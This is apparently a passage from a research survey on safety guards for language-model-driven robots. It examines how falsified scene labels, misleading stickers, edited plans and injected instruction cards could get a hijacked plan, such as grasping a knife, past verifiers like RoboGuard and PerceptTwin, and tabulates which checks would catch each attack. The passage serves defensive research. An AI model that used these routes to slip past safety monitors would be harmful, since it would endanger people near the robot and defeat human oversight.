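$$\text{block}(a) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad a = \text{grasp}(x) \ \text{and} \ \ell(x) \in \{\text{knife}, \text{fork}, \text{hammer}\}$$

where $x$ is the object the robot is about to grasp and $\ell(x)$ is its label in the scene state. The label is the only fact about the object that the rule uses. Suppose the planner and the rule share the same scene state, and an attacker may have swapped the two labels.

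| Labels | Plan | Object the gripper would reach | Label the rule uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Pick up the carrot | Carrot | carrot | Allow |
| True | Pick up the knife | Knife | knife | Block |
| Swapped | Pick up the carrot | Knife | carrot | Allow |
| Swapped | Pick up the knife | Carrot | knife | Block |

The rule stops a hijacked plan that names the knife when the labels are true, but when they are swapped, it lets the robot pick up the knife and would stop it from picking up the carrot. The logic is the same in all four rows, so testing the rule more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem.

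The rule also has a practical drawback. A kitchen robot may need to use a knife, as the robot in the vegetable test did. If the rule allows knives, a hijacked plan to pick one up can pass every safety check, because picking up a knife is not dangerous in itself. Only comparing the plan with the user's instruction would show that the robot should be picking up something else. A robot therefore needs both kinds of check, even though consistency checks are weak against an adaptive attacker.

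### A correct proof from false facts

The carrot example illustrates the main objection to grounding checks, which is that even a perfect verifier will approve a harmful plan if its information about the scene is false. Let $\hat{S}$ be the recorded scene state, $S^*$ the real scene and $\pi$ the plan. A verifier proves that

$$\pi \text{ is safe in } \hat{S}$$

but the user needs to know whether $\pi$ is safe in $S^*$. The first implies the second only if the two scenes agree on every fact that matters to the rules, and if the rules cover every relevant danger. Wang, Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction in GAVEL between the graph the robot uses and the hidden physical state, but they use it to handle objects the robot hasn't found yet, not an attacker.

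The false-fact attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues would exploit this gap if the verifier used the same records as the planner. Liu, Guo and colleagues call the result a "predictive safety illusion".

Two of the experiments above unintentionally show how much the checks depend on the map. In one, a physical test of RoboGuard, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard wrote a constraint about the person only after the person appeared on the map, then stopped the robot from approaching. An attacker who could keep the person off the map would probably prevent RoboGuard from writing that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

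The other experiment is PerceptTwin's bomb scenario. The researchers relabelled a plastic toy as a bomb in the map, and the judge treated it as a bomb. If a real bomb had been labelled as a toy, the judge would have had little reason to object. Users couldn't mislead the judge as easily through the prompt. It still forbade using a knife near a person when the prompt claimed that the knife was foam.

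None of the reported tests of GAVEL, VIRF, RoboGuard, SafeGate, PerceptTwin or RoboSafe included an attacker who falsified the scene record. Liu, Guo and colleagues surveyed 61 defence studies and found that 46 cover the robot's actions and the software that carries them out, while only eight cover the scene state. They discuss RoboGuard, RoboSafe and SafeGate among the defences for scene state, but all three use information about the scene to judge actions, and none compares that information with a second source.

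RoboSafe is a partial exception to the objection because its guard makes its own list of objects from the camera image. If an attacker changed only the planner's written record, the guard's list could still be correct. A sticker or printed pattern would be more dangerous because it would also appear in the guard's camera image.

### What could expose a false record

#### Recording where each fact came from

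Liu, Guo and colleagues propose storing each fact with its source, the time it arrived, evidence that nobody has altered it, and the decisions it may influence. If an attacker wrote a false label into the robot's software, the label would then lack a valid source. A false label caused by a sticker would be harder to detect, because it would have come from the robot's own camera and vision software.

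The closest measured result is AuthGuard-R's success against injected mission changes. It checks whether a source has the authority to change the mission, but not whether the source's information is true, and even a trusted sensor can be wrong.

#### Comparing sensors and earlier observations

A second sensor helps most if the attack doesn't affect it. A sticker might make a robot label a knife "carrot", but it wouldn't change the knife's shape, which a depth sensor could measure, or its weight, which a force sensor in the wrist could estimate after the grasp. Two ordinary cameras would give less protection, because the same printed cloth could appear in both images.

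The robot could also compare the current scene with its earlier observations. If object 1 was a knife a second ago and is now a carrot, the robot should stop and look again. This wouldn't work against an attacker who had falsified the record from the start, and a real change, such as a person swapping the objects, could cause a false alarm.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea with VIRF. They added contradictory facts to the scene, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, and uncertain ones, such as an unknown liquid. In every case, the system asked a question instead of approving a dangerous plan. Because these were artificial errors rather than attacks, and each contradiction was within a single record, the result gives little evidence about an attacker who makes all the altered records agree.

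#### Isolating the judge from the planner

RoboGuard provides the best evidence for isolating the part of the system that makes safety decisions, because even an attacker with full knowledge of its internal state succeeded only 5.2% of the time. However, Ravichandran and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that received the user's prompt, so their results show that the whole system resists jailbreaks, but not how much isolation contributes.

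PerceptTwin's judge is less isolated because it receives the user's request. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the user can't otherwise tamper with the judge or with the model that labels objects. They suggest running the judge after every step when the request may be malicious, although this uses more resources.

Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or the same scene state. RoboGuard used GPT-4o for both the planner and the constraints, and PerceptTwin used GPT-5 for both its judge and its strongest planner. Even a different model would offer little protection if it received the same false label. Isolating the judge protects it from the user's words, but detecting a false record requires independent evidence about the scene.

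### Which check could notice which attack

In the table, "Tested" marks results from experiments, including those on consistency checks and sign attacks. The other entries are inferences from how the checks work. The last column covers recorded sources, other sensors and earlier observations.

| Attack | Compare plan with instruction | Check plan against scene graph | Apply safety rules | Rehearse or predict the outcome | Check the facts independently |
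|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | No, the plan matches the request | No, if the action is possible | Tested: RoboGuard and RoboSafe stopped most attempts | Tested: PerceptTwin caught it in one scenario | No |
| Edited trace that names the knife | Tested: swapped object names detected almost perfectly, but only at chance level with an adaptive attacker | Yes, if the goal comes from the user's instruction | Only if a rule forbids the knife | Probably, if the judge has the user's request | No, the facts are true |
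| Printed pattern that makes the trace target the knife | Tested: detectors rejected 87% to 92% of attacks by an attacker who did not expect them | Only if the pattern doesn't also corrupt the graph | Only if the knife's label is correct and a rule forbids it | Only if the map is correct | Probably, with a sensor the pattern doesn't affect |
| Card ordering the robot to take the knife | Tested: a second model call cut GPT-4o's rate of obeying notes from 27.0% to 4.1% | Yes, if the goal comes from the user's instruction | Only if a rule forbids the knife | Probably, if the judge has the user's request | No, the card is real |
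| Swapped labels in the scene state | No | No, if it uses the same record | No, if they use the same record | No, if it uses the same record | Probably |
| Sticker that names the wrong object | No | No, if the false label enters the graph | Only if other facts contradict the label | Only if the copy reveals the object's real shape | Probably, from shape or weight |
| Trap layout in which every fact is true | No | Only with a rule about objects supporting one another | Only with a rule about objects supporting one another | Tested: a guard trained on such scenes cut hazards by 76.3 percentage points in simulation | No, the facts are true |
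| Wrong movement after a sound plan | No | No, if it checks only the plan | Possibly, once the gripper is holding the knife | No, if it rehearses only the plan | Possibly, once the robot touches the knife |
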